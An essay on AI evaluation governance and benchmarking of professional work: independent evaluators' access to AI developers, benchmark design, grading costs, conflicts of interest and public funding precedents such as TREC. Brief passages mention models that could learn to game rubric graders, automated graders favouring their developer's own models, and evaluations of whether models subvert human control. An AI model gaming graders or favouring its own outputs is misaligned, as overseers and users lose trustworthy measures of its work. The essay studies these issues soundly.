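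Despite the redactions, the public learned something from METR's access that it wouldn't otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

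In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is fairly good evidence that the company doesn't use redactions to remove every awkward finding. It is weaker evidence about findings that would have more serious consequences for Anthropic, such as a recommendation to stop training a model.

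### Checking the agreements against AEF-1

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness in reporting. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot in its final report. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare their conditions without studying each contract.

METR and Transluce do well on independence because neither takes a fee for this work. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Goodfire would find it harder to qualify because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

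Transluce's pilot also illustrates Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 doesn't stop developers from using future access as leverage. The pilot is due to end in mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. So OpenAI may be deciding how much access to grant next while Transluce is deciding how harshly to describe what it saw in the pilot. Transluce could protect itself by getting the terms of the broader assessment in writing before it finishes its report on the pilot.

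Transluce's pilot looks stronger on access than Apollo's, a difference hidden by calling both projects "embedded assessments". Transluce wants to know whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good, and it will see selected tests and a large number of transcripts. That may be enough if OpenAI hasn't selected only its best tests. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models subvert human control at any stage from training to internal use, and it says its access is too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation.

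The agreements are most open about their own limits and much less open about evidence. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat an analysis of data that Anthropic has redacted, so the November report falls short of the international network's advice on repeatable methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face may soon have this problem itself, because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

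### What employees can tell an evaluator

Some of the most useful evidence inside a company never appears in a document. Apollo can talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week to save money. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can publish the fact without OpenAI's help. If the logs no longer exist, OpenAI decides whether readers hear about it. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting this rule, since the engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that left no written record. Apollo could reduce the problem by publishing how many confirmations it requested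 and how many OpenAI declined, since one refusal out of 30 would worry readers much less than 20 would.

Contracts also can't help if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of researchers accused of sharing information with METR has led to a dispute over what employees may tell evaluators. OpenAI's position has some force, because a developer that gives evaluators access through agreed channels can reasonably object if staff pass on secrets through other channels. If it couldn't enforce its rules, it would also have to treat all its evaluators' contacts with staff as possible leaks. In the researchers' favour, evaluators depend on hearing things that managers would rather not tell them, and an engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed may keep quiet even in an authorised interview.

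Much depends on what the researchers shared and whether METR already had a right to see it. Passing on the design of an unreleased model would be a serious breach, but warning METR that its records were incomplete would help it do the job OpenAI invited it to do. Future agreements could prevent some of these disputes by listing subjects employees may always discuss with an evaluator, such as safety incidents and missing records, and by forbidding the developer to punish them for doing so.

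## How professional work is measured and who owns the tests

A law firm comparing two AI products for drafting contracts has to decide which drafts are better, and check enough of them to rule out luck. A published test can save the firm this work, but the firm then depends on whoever wrote the tasks and marked the answers.

### Why professional work is hard to score

Much professional work ends in a document, such as a contract or a treatment plan, that has no single correct version. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks, "Can I be fired for telling my coworker my salary?" Two good answers might have few words in common. Designers of legal tests often avoid this problem by using multiple choice. These tests are easy to mark but leave out much of a lawyer's job, which is to find the relevant rule and apply it to the facts.

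The right answer also depends on where the person works, so a grader who knows only American law could mark a correct answer about Germany as wrong. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 1,100 legal and financial questions from 114 countries and territories, an average of fewer than ten questions per place.

Experts disagree with one another. Any competent lawyer can spot a hopeless lawsuit, but good lawyers differ about many of the cases clients bring. Designers of ordinary benchmarks sometimes drop disputed questions, which in law would leave only the easy ones. Guha and colleagues suggest grading the argument in an answer instead of its prediction, by checking whether it includes the best points on each side. This is closer to what clients pay for, but it requires someone to read every answer.

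The best raw material for tests is mostly confidential. Law firms have thousands of real files and hospitals have patient records, but legal privilege and privacy rules stop them from handing these over. Published court opinions are free to use, but cases with an obvious answer are less likely to result in one, so a test built from these opinions would contain too many close calls.

### Choosing and writing the tasks

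Most designers therefore ask professionals to recreate their work. OpenAI did this on a large scale for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that compares AI with people in 44 occupations. The test covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the occupations that earn the most in total wages, provided people do most of the work on a computer.

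They then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each professional turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished product. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a typical task would take a professional about seven hours.

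GDPval's rule for choosing occupations oddly included concierges and private detectives but left out doctors. Its health tasks come from nurses, nurse practitioners, managers, office supervisors and medical secretaries, so a hospital can't use it to compare a model with a physician.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. Their test, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers the 11 fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including law, finance and chip design, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection suits investors who want to follow the best models, but it would serve the public poorly, because a legal aid office may depend heavily on AI without bringing a developer much revenue. Guha and colleagues share this concern, since legal benchmarks tend to reflect the interests of institutions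 that can afford to build them.

A test also needs enough tasks in each occupation. OpenAI's published comparisons use a public set of 220 tasks, or five per occupation, and a law firm can't conclude much from five legal tasks. Even with all 30 tasks for an occupation, the win rate of a model that won half its comparisons would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The public set covers only 14% of the work tasks that OpenAI counted in the US government's occupational database. OpenAI also left out work that requires confidential personal data, specialist software or conversations with other people, which rules out a large part of what lawyers and nurses do.

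### Marking the answers

GDPval relies on blind comparison. A professional from the relevant occupation receives the request and two or more unlabelled results, one of them by a human, and ranks them, so nobody has to write down in advance everything that makes a legal brief good. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing style, so graders may still recognise the AI. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

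A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses were. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated roughly 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. At that rate, a model that loses 500 of 1,000 comparisons would fail catastrophically in 15 of them, and a professional firm should care more about those 15 than about whether the model won 48% or 52% of the time.

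PRBench uses rubrics instead. The author of each question writes between 10 and 30 yes-or-no criteria and gives each one a weight from −10 to 10. Good features earn points and errors lose them. The score for one answer is the sum of the weights of all the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a question about selling a company might have these four criteria (a real rubric would have more):

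| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the tax rule that applies | 10 | Yes |
| Warns about the filing deadline | 6 | Yes |
| Estimates the tax due | 4 | No |
| Recommends an unlawful structure | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 points out of a possible 20, or 40%. A developer can see exactly where it lost marks, which is harder to see in a blind comparison. However, graders can penalise only the errors that the author foresaw, so an answer that cites an invented court case loses no points for it if no criterion covers such cases.

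A model's score also depends on how the test combines its criteria. Some tests give partial credit, while others give credit only if the answer meets every criterion. If a model meets each of 17 criteria 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it averages 95% under partial credit but meets all 17 on only 42% of tasks. Partial credit suits a draft that a lawyer will edit, and the all-or-nothing rule suits a document that will be sent without review.

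Both methods need a check on whether experts agree. On GDPval, two graders agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when only one of them sees a tie. Graders who picked winners at random would score 50%. Disagreement partly averages out over many gradings, and OpenAI used three answers per task and three graders per answer. The disagreement still suggests that professionals' preferences depend a good deal on taste.

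On PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Agreement was lower when two experts applied the criteria to answers. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.59. If each expert judged that answers met 60% of the criteria, they would have agreed about 80% of the time, differing on about three criteria out of 17. Professionals seem to find it easier to agree on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it.

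### What a test costs

Suppose an organisation wants 500 tasks, each of which takes a professional 10 hours to write, and pays $100 an hour. Writing the tasks costs $500,000. If five reviewers then each spend an hour on every task, reviewing adds $250,000.

Marking costs more. If the organisation tests 20 models, it has 10,000 answers to mark. Having two experts spend an hour each on every answer would take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million. Four rounds a year would cost $8 million, nearly METR's whole budget for 2025. The organisation could save money by marking only new models, at $100,000 each.

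The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, and then of replacing most of the experts with an automated grader that costs 50 cents per answer.

| How the organisation marks 10,000 answers | Cost of one round |
|---|---|
| Two experts, one hour each, at $100 an hour | $2 million |
| The same, but 109 minutes each | $3.6 million |
| The same, but at $400 an hour | $8 million |
| Nine gradings for each task and model | $9 million |
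| Automated grader, with two experts checking 25 answers per model | $105,000 |
| Automated grader, with two experts checking 140 answers per model | $565,000 |

GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes when they first saw a task, and OpenAI used nine gradings per task. Both figures suggest that $2 million is a low estimate. So does the hourly rate, since Guha and colleagues note that lawyers can charge clients more than $1,000 an hour.

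Volunteers can reduce these costs. A group of lawyers, law students and researchers built CUAD, a benchmark of 500 contracts with 13,000 expert annotations, largely without pay. The organisers estimated that it would otherwise have cost more than $2 million. The students needed between 70 and 100 hours of training. LegalBench, another volunteer effort, collected more than 160 small legal tasks from many contributors. Volunteers work well for building a test once, but they're harder to rely on for marking thousands of answers every few months.

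### Letting a model do the marking

An automated grader cuts the cost of a round by about 95% in the cheaper version above, but the saving depends on how many of its grades experts check. If the grader makes mistakes on 10% of answers, checking 25 answers per model measures that error rate only to within about 12 percentage points, so the organisation could easily miss a bias towards one developer. Checking 140 answers per model narrows the margin to about 5 points and still saves more than 70%.

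There is a real risk that an automated grader will favour its own developer's models. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on answers from OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often prefer their own responses. Guha and colleagues add that automated graders tend to prefer longer answers. A careless human grader's mistakes partly cancel out over 500 tasks, but a grader that wrongly passes an extra three in every 100 answers from one developer gives that developer a three-point advantage however many tasks the test has.

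OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the automated grader as less reliable than experts, and OpenAI doesn't use it to replace them.

Scale AI, which owns PRBench, uses a model to grade answers. It compared three models with human experts on 101 tasks. Two of them agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Scale chose OpenAI's o4-mini because it was cheap. OpenAI's GPT-5 models then led the rankings, perhaps deservedly. The comparison with experts included answers from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Scale pooled the grades for those two models, so its published averages can't show whether o4-mini graded GPT-5 more leniently.

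Guha and colleagues ask whether a model that struggles with legal questions can be trusted to mark answers to them. A good rubric makes this less of a problem, because it is easier to check whether an answer mentions a 30-day deadline than to know that the deadline is 30 days. The rubric supplies the legal knowledge, so it needs an update whenever the law changes.

Developers can also train models to satisfy a rubric, and researchers already use rubrics as a reward in training. A model trained this way might learn to mention everything a grader could be looking for. On PRBench, that strategy doesn't seem to have been enough to earn the top scores, at least in 2025, since some models wrote answers nearly twice as long as the top models' answers and still scored lower.

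Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, try to build expert judgement into the grader more directly. Working for Forum AI, which develops automated graders, they interviewed senior experts about actual AI answers and turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. A largely separate group of experts used the standards to label a set of answers. Engineers then adjusted the grader to match those labels as closely as they could, without changing the standards to suit it.

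Forum AI first applied its method to AI's reporting of news. On unseen examples, two experts' agreement about source quality was 0.83 on one measure and 0.69 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The grader came close to the experts' consensus, and a frontier model without this preparation did worse on every measure of source quality. These results are promising, but Forum AI was testing its own method, and results for news may not carry over to medicine. When experts still disagree after discussion, Forum AI takes a majority vote. In law, that could mark a reasonable minority opinion as wrong, so a legal version should give credit for either view.

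### What the scores leave out

Even with careful experts and reliable marking, a test can measure the wrong thing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarises a review of 445 AI benchmarks, about half of which aimed to measure abstract ideas such as reasoning or harmlessness without defining them clearly. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so many reported differences could be due to chance.

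One of the institute's examples is a model that does well on multiple-choice medical exams and so gets a reputation for being as good as a doctor. Passing exams is a small part of a doctor's work. Exam questions state the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to find out which facts matter. GDPval has a milder version of this problem. When OpenAI cut the benchmark's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

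The institute also warns against tests that mix up two skills, such as solving a puzzle and presenting the answer in a complicated format. GPT-5 had formatting trouble on GDPval, where more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Telling it to check its files removed the squares and helped raise its win rate by five points. A researcher studying legal reasoning should treat such squares as a distraction, but a client who receives the PDF will reasonably think the work is bad. A test's owner therefore has to decide what to measure before deciding whether formatting should count.

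Professional tasks also put unusual demands on the service that runs a model. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, tested the same model on 128 business tasks through two hosting companies and got scores of 26 and 62. They later found that one host rejected requests with more than four images, although the test could require 13, and that the other cut off very long answers. The researchers work for Iterate.ai and keep their tasks secret, so outsiders can't easily repeat the result. Still, the result is a good reason for anyone publishing a score to name the host as well as the model.

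Even a valid score can mislead a firm about what it will gain. OpenAI reported that models completed GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but acknowledged that this figure ignored human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long the work takes when a professional reviews GPT-5's answer and redoes the task unless the answer is better than a human's. An average task takes 404 minutes by hand. With GPT-5, the professional spends an average of 109 minutes on the review and redoes 61% of the tasks. Including the model's own time, the average comes to about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. Newer models should save more time, but a firm that needs to check every answer won't get close to a 100-fold speedup.

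### Who owns the main tests

The table compares five tests. The details of HealthBench, APEX and CorpFin come from Akyürek and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

| Test | Owner | What the owner sells | Tasks | Marking | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | AI models | 1,320 in 44 occupations | Experts, by blind comparison | 220 are public |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | AI models | 5,000 in health | A model, with 48,562 criteria | Public |
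| PRBench | Scale AI | Training data and expert labour | 1,100 in law and finance | A model, with 19,356 criteria | Public, apart from a holdout set |
| APEX | Mercor | Training data and expert labour | 200 in law, finance, consulting and health care | A model, with 5,818 criteria | Private |
| CorpFin v2 | Vals AI | Testing | 858 on credit agreements | A model, with reference answers | Private |

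OpenAI, Scale AI and Mercor all have a commercial interest in the results of the tests they developed.

To its credit, OpenAI published first GDPval results in which a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, ranked highest, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Fortune, 2025). Artificial Analysis, an outside company, now runs its own version of GDPval, listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and in June 2026 it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, ahead of GPT-5.5. An outside tester can prevent a developer from running a test unfairly, but Artificial Analysis still uses tasks that OpenAI chose.

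OpenAI also has an advantage in preparing for the test. It found that it could train an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval. OpenAI has all 1,320 tasks, while its competitors can see only 220. OpenAI could fix this by giving the private tasks to an outside body and writing no more of them itself.

OpenAI's position is stronger still on health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives these scores on a version of the test called HealthBench Professional:

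| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 52.1% |

OpenAI owns the test, ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to mark their answers. When Anthropic's service refused a request to Fable 5.1, OpenAI substituted an answer from Opus 5, which may help explain why Fable 5.1 scored lower than the older Fable 5. OpenAI disclosed all this in a footnote, and adjusted the scores for length so that long answers wouldn't have an advantage. But the announcement gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's lead of 2.5 points is larger than chance or a slightly biased grader could produce. A change log shows that OpenAI corrected some of its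 published HealthBench values for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September. Doctors who relied on the scores would have good reason to want someone else to mark a sample of the same answers.

Vals AI has no model of its own to promote. In *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, it describes its benchmarks as "unbiased" and says it runs all its evaluations itself. In its overall index of 6 October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 63.1%. A bank that reviews loans would learn more from the CorpFin benchmark alone, because the overall index includes other kinds of work. Vals AI also reports on finished products, such as the legal research tool Alexi, which are closer to what a law firm would buy. A company that sells testing can still depend on the developers it ranks, as Arena does, so a cautious buyer would ask Vals AI who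 its clients are.

Harvey sells AI products to lawyers and owns a legal test called LAB. It buys other companies' models, so it has a good reason to find out which is best. But its head of applied research praised GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's announcement, so Harvey is helping to advertise the kind of model its test ranks. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 18.5% of LAB's tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 7.7%. Noeri sells specialised AI systems, and its own system completed 40.5%.

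Noeri also ran PRBench in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 40.2% and Noeri's system 66.0%. When Scale launched the test a year earlier, the best scores were about 50%. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because Noeri may have used different questions or a different grader. Noeri's system is a cheap open model that the company specialised for this kind of task, so its lead may be weak evidence of how it would handle other legal work.

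### When data suppliers write the tests

Unlike developers, who want high scores, a data supplier can benefit from low ones. If a test shows that models are bad at tax law, developers have a reason to buy training data from tax lawyers. Scale's summary of PRBench emphasises that the best models scored only 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law on the "Hard" questions. These are the half on which the tested models did worst, so the scores were bound to be lower than on the full set, where the best were 0.51 and 0.50. Scale's choice isn't evidence of bad faith, because hard questions are useful for comparing strong models, and OpenAI's HealthBench has a hard subset too.

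Scale's analysis also shows developers where they might want more data. On criteria about international corporate tax, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and xAI's Grok-4 only 0.16. Akyürek and colleagues suggest using such results to guide further training. Such results are useful to xAI and potentially to Scale, which could sell xAI the data.

A supplier could also favour a customer without meaning to. Suppose 40 tax lawyers write 2,000 training tasks for one developer and later write 50 tasks for a public benchmark, following the same instructions. None of the 50 appears in the training data, so a search for contamination finds nothing. But the developer's model has learned what these lawyers like to see in an answer, while the model of a competitor that bought its data elsewhere has not. There is no evidence that this happened with PRBench or APEX, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect,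 especially in APEX, whose tasks are private.

Other tests now also depend on suppliers. SemiAnalysis credits 14 data partners, including Chakra for law and Living Context for finance, with helping to build the 206 tasks in its *GDPx* test. The best model scored 12% at the launch on 2 November 2026. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The problem can arise even if SemiAnalysis is not a data supplier itself, because its partners may sell similar tasks to the developers it ranks.

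Excluding suppliers from testing would be wasteful, because they have already found and screened hundreds of professionals whom a university or professional body would otherwise have to recruit. Suppliers could instead have different people write the tests and the training data, and publish which of the tested developers are customers. Scale could also publish each model's score on PRBench's public questions next to its score on the holdout set. This comparison wouldn't show whether a model benefited from training data written by the same people as the test, since the same lawyers may have written both sets of questions. The holdout questions should therefore come from professionals who have never worked for the supplier.

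## Public funding for benchmarks

Companies own most of the leading tests of professional work, partly because the people who would benefit most from a test rarely have enough reason to pay for it. Suppose a legal benchmark costs C to build, and each of n law firms would gain b from it by choosing a better AI product. The benchmark is worth building if n × b is greater than C, but if b is less than C, no firm will pay for it alone.

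Writing and reviewing 500 legal tasks and having experts mark 20 models' answers would cost about $2.75 million at $100 an hour. If 2,000 firms each gained $5,000 from the results, they would gain $10 million in total, more than three times the cost. But a firm that paid the whole bill itself would get back only $5,000.

The firms could split the bill at $1,375 each. But each firm would know that the project would probably go ahead or fail regardless of its share, and that it could read the published scores without paying. If enough firms wait for others to pay, the benchmark won't be built.

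A company could sell the results instead of publishing them, but then some firms would go without. Suppose 100 large firms would each pay up to $40,000 for the results and 1,900 small ones up to $1,000. At $40,000, the seller earns $4 million and covers its costs, but the small firms go without results worth $1.9 million to them, although sharing the results with them would cost almost nothing. At $1,000, every firm buys, but the seller earns only $2 million and loses money. Charging large firms more would help, as long as they couldn't get the results from the small ones.

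Vendors pay because a benchmark is worth much more to them than to any one user. Suppose a developer sells $500 million of AI a year to law firms and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar. If coming first on a legal benchmark raised those sales by 2%, the developer would earn an extra $6 million, over twice what the benchmark cost. Funding the benchmark would also let it learn where its model fails, influence what counts as good legal work and perhaps see the questions before its competitors, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

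Vendors produce benchmarks, but not always the ones users need. A test of housing law for legal aid offices might be worth $10 million to tenants and almost nothing to an AI vendor. Public money would do the most good on tests like this, where users gain a lot and vendors have little reason to pay.

### The Text Retrieval Conference

The US government faced a similar problem with search software around 1990. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, explain that researchers needed large collections of documents to test their methods, but few organisations would build them because most of the benefit would go to others. The largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The lack of larger collections also held back commercial use. The online search company DIALOG was reluctant to adopt newer statistical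 methods because nobody had tested them at scale.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a much larger collection for one of its programmes. Harman finished it in 1991, with about 750,000 documents, and proposed sharing it with everyone and holding a competition. About 25 organisations took part in the first Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, in 1992.

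A TREC test collection has three parts: the documents, a set of questions, and expert judgements of which documents are relevant to each question. The judgements are the expensive part. With 50 questions and 750,000 documents, experts would have to make 37.5 million judgements. TREC avoided this with pooling, a method the Cambridge researcher Karen Spärck Jones proposed in the 1970s. Each search system ranks the documents, and the experts read only the top 100 from each system. With 25 systems, they read at most 2,500 documents per question, or 125,000 in all. The drawback is that a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that all the earlier ones missed.

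Participants received the documents around March and the questions in late spring, and usually had six to eight weeks to return their results. This left little time to adjust a system to the questions. Researchers who did not attend the conference could still use the collections afterwards. Of 93 American researchers surveyed for the 2010 study, 91 had used a collection and 77 had attended a workshop.

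Rowe and colleagues asked these researchers how much TREC's resources had been worth to them. They estimated the total benefit between 1991 and 2009 at $105 million, or $153 million after extending the estimate to other American organisations. TREC cost NIST and its partners $29 million, and users spent about $1 million more on adopting its resources. Rowe and colleagues discounted these sums by 7% a year, because money spent early could have earned a return elsewhere. After discounting, costs were $16 million and benefits were $53 million or $81 million, a return of $3.35 to $5.07 on each dollar.

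The true return may be lower, because NIST commissioned the study, the researchers surveyed were valuing something they had received free, and people who found TREC useless were less likely to respond. But on the lower estimate, respondents would have had to overstate the benefits more than threefold for TREC to have lost money. The estimate also leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which the study converts into as many as 3.15 billion hours saved for American users. The estimate of hours saved depends on researchers' guesses about the importance of their own field, so it is too speculative to add to the return.

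TREC also tested search in professional fields. It added a legal track in 2006, and NIST (2011) described a test on medical records, in which a system had to recognise the many phrases doctors and nurses use for a history of smoking. These are useful precedents for publicly funded tests in law and medicine, although it is easier to judge whether a document is relevant than whether a legal argument is sound.

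### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. A developer packages its algorithm as a finished program, encrypts it and sends it to NIST, which runs it on photographs that the developer never sees. NIST provides no training images, and the program may not learn from the test photographs or contact an outside server. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops all of that developer's tests and deletes the developer's reports, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

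NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entries and commits NIST to publishing all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software, so it can't hide a bad result. It can usually submit only one algorithm every four months, partly to limit how far it can tune its software to the test. At that rate, Meta would have needed almost nine years to test the 27 versions it tried privately on Arena, and NIST would have published all 27 scores.

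Taxpayers fund the tests, and developers pay no fee, though they do pay to adapt their software to NIST's system. Romine, the head of NIST's information technology laboratory, told Congress in 2020 that the FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had supplied photographs (*Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*). A private tester would struggle to obtain such data. Governments also hold tax returns, court files and health records that could make good tests of professional work, but those records would need strict privacy protection.

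*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports a test of 127 algorithms on 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. It also repeats a 2013 test that searched for a face among 1.6 million people. The best algorithm in 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, and the best in 2018 failed in 0.23%. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the 2013 winner.

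The large gains came when developers switched to neural networks, so the test does not deserve most of the credit for this improvement. NIST had also tested algorithms in 2010 and 2013, and between those years the leading developer cut its misses by only about 30%. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) still concludes that NIST's testing helped drive progress, and recommends continuing it. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI sponsored that report, as the trade publication Biometric Update noted, and both agencies had supplied data for the tests.

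There is better evidence that the test helped buyers. In 2018, algorithms' error rates in a given use ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, so a police force that chose badly could buy a nearly useless product. Grother and colleagues advised users to check whether their installed software was older than the new algorithms. NIST has also worked with the US border agency to choose algorithms and settings.

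The tests also revealed differences in accuracy between demographic groups that a single average score would have hidden. In 2019 NIST compared 189 algorithms. When they checked whether two photographs showed the same person, the rate of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Most algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces more often than white ones, though some from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces. A public test of legal AI could similarly report results by country or type of client, which a vendor might prefer to leave out.

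NIST's method would work well for AI models that anyone can download, because the tester could run them on its own computers. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the developer would receive them, so the method wouldn't work. TREC's practice of writing new questions for each round suits closed models better, though it costs more.

### What governments pay for now

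Governments spend far more on AI today than they spent on TREC, but the programmes below pay for little testing of professional work.

| Programme | Date | Sum | Professional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge, United States | 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million per project | No |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme, United Kingdom | August 2026 | £100 million over its lifetime | Partly, through the health service |
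| Four security programmes, United Kingdom | October 2026 | £415 million | No |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities, European Union | 2023, for five years | More than €220 million | Partly, through health care |
| AI Office safety tender, European Union | 2025 | About €9 million | No |
| Confiance.ai, France | 2021 to 2024 | About €45 million | No |

In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) are planning AI Forge to fund research on how models work and how to control them, according to the grants company Granted. In July, NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* (2026) invited proposals for scientific datasets. The datasets could support new benchmarks in biology or engineering, but those benchmarks wouldn't test whether a model can do an accountant's job.

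The U.S. Senate's bipartisan bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have a NIST centre catalogue existing AI tests and check how well they work. The centre would also hold meetings to speed up standards in fields such as health care, and help federal agencies run their own evaluations. Checking existing tests would be a cheap and useful start, because it could show that an existing legal benchmark is sound and that nobody needs to pay for a new one.

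The British procurement scheme, which HM Treasury announced on 31 August in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), comes closer to professional work. Salvador's *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (2026) reports that one of the first four challenges concerns productivity in the National Health Service (NHS) and another concerns the security testing of AI agents. But the scheme exists to buy and test British products, so it may not show a hospital how they compare with the best American models.

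Two months later, security programmes received about two thirds of the £621 million listed in another British AI plan. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. Public programmes can therefore also depend on developers for resources.

The EU's testing facilities cover health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. They mainly help companies try out products before selling them, so doctors can't use them as a public ranking of products. The AI Office's tender pays for help evaluating severe risks. In France, Confiance.ai developed methods for making AI reliable in industries such as aerospace and cars. The French government set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in 2025 by linking existing public bodies. Its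 work on model performance could extend to the professions, but it also began with work on security and regulation.

### Ways to spend the money

A grant suits a new kind of test because the government doesn't have to know the best design in advance. A $3 million grant would pay for the 500-task legal benchmark and one round of expert marking, but would leave only $250,000 for the next round. Researchers also get more recognition for publishing a new benchmark than for maintaining an old one. A funder could hold back a third of the grant for updates, though the first version would then have to be smaller.

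Prizes let the government pay only for success. But if ten equally good teams compete for $1 million, each would win $100,000 on average, so none has much reason to spend more than that on its entry. Serious professional tests cost far more. The judges would also need a reliable way to tell which benchmark was best. Prizes would work better for finding faults. The government could, for example, pay $1,000 to anyone who proves that an answer key is wrong.

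A procurement contract lets the government specify what it needs, own the tasks and require regular updates. This works best when the government uses the product itself. The NHS has to know whether an AI system writes safe discharge letters, so it has a reason to pay for an accurate test even if nobody else does. If the British scheme set aside 2% of its £100 million for independent testing and required companies to accept publication, it would have £2 million for tests that other hospitals could use.

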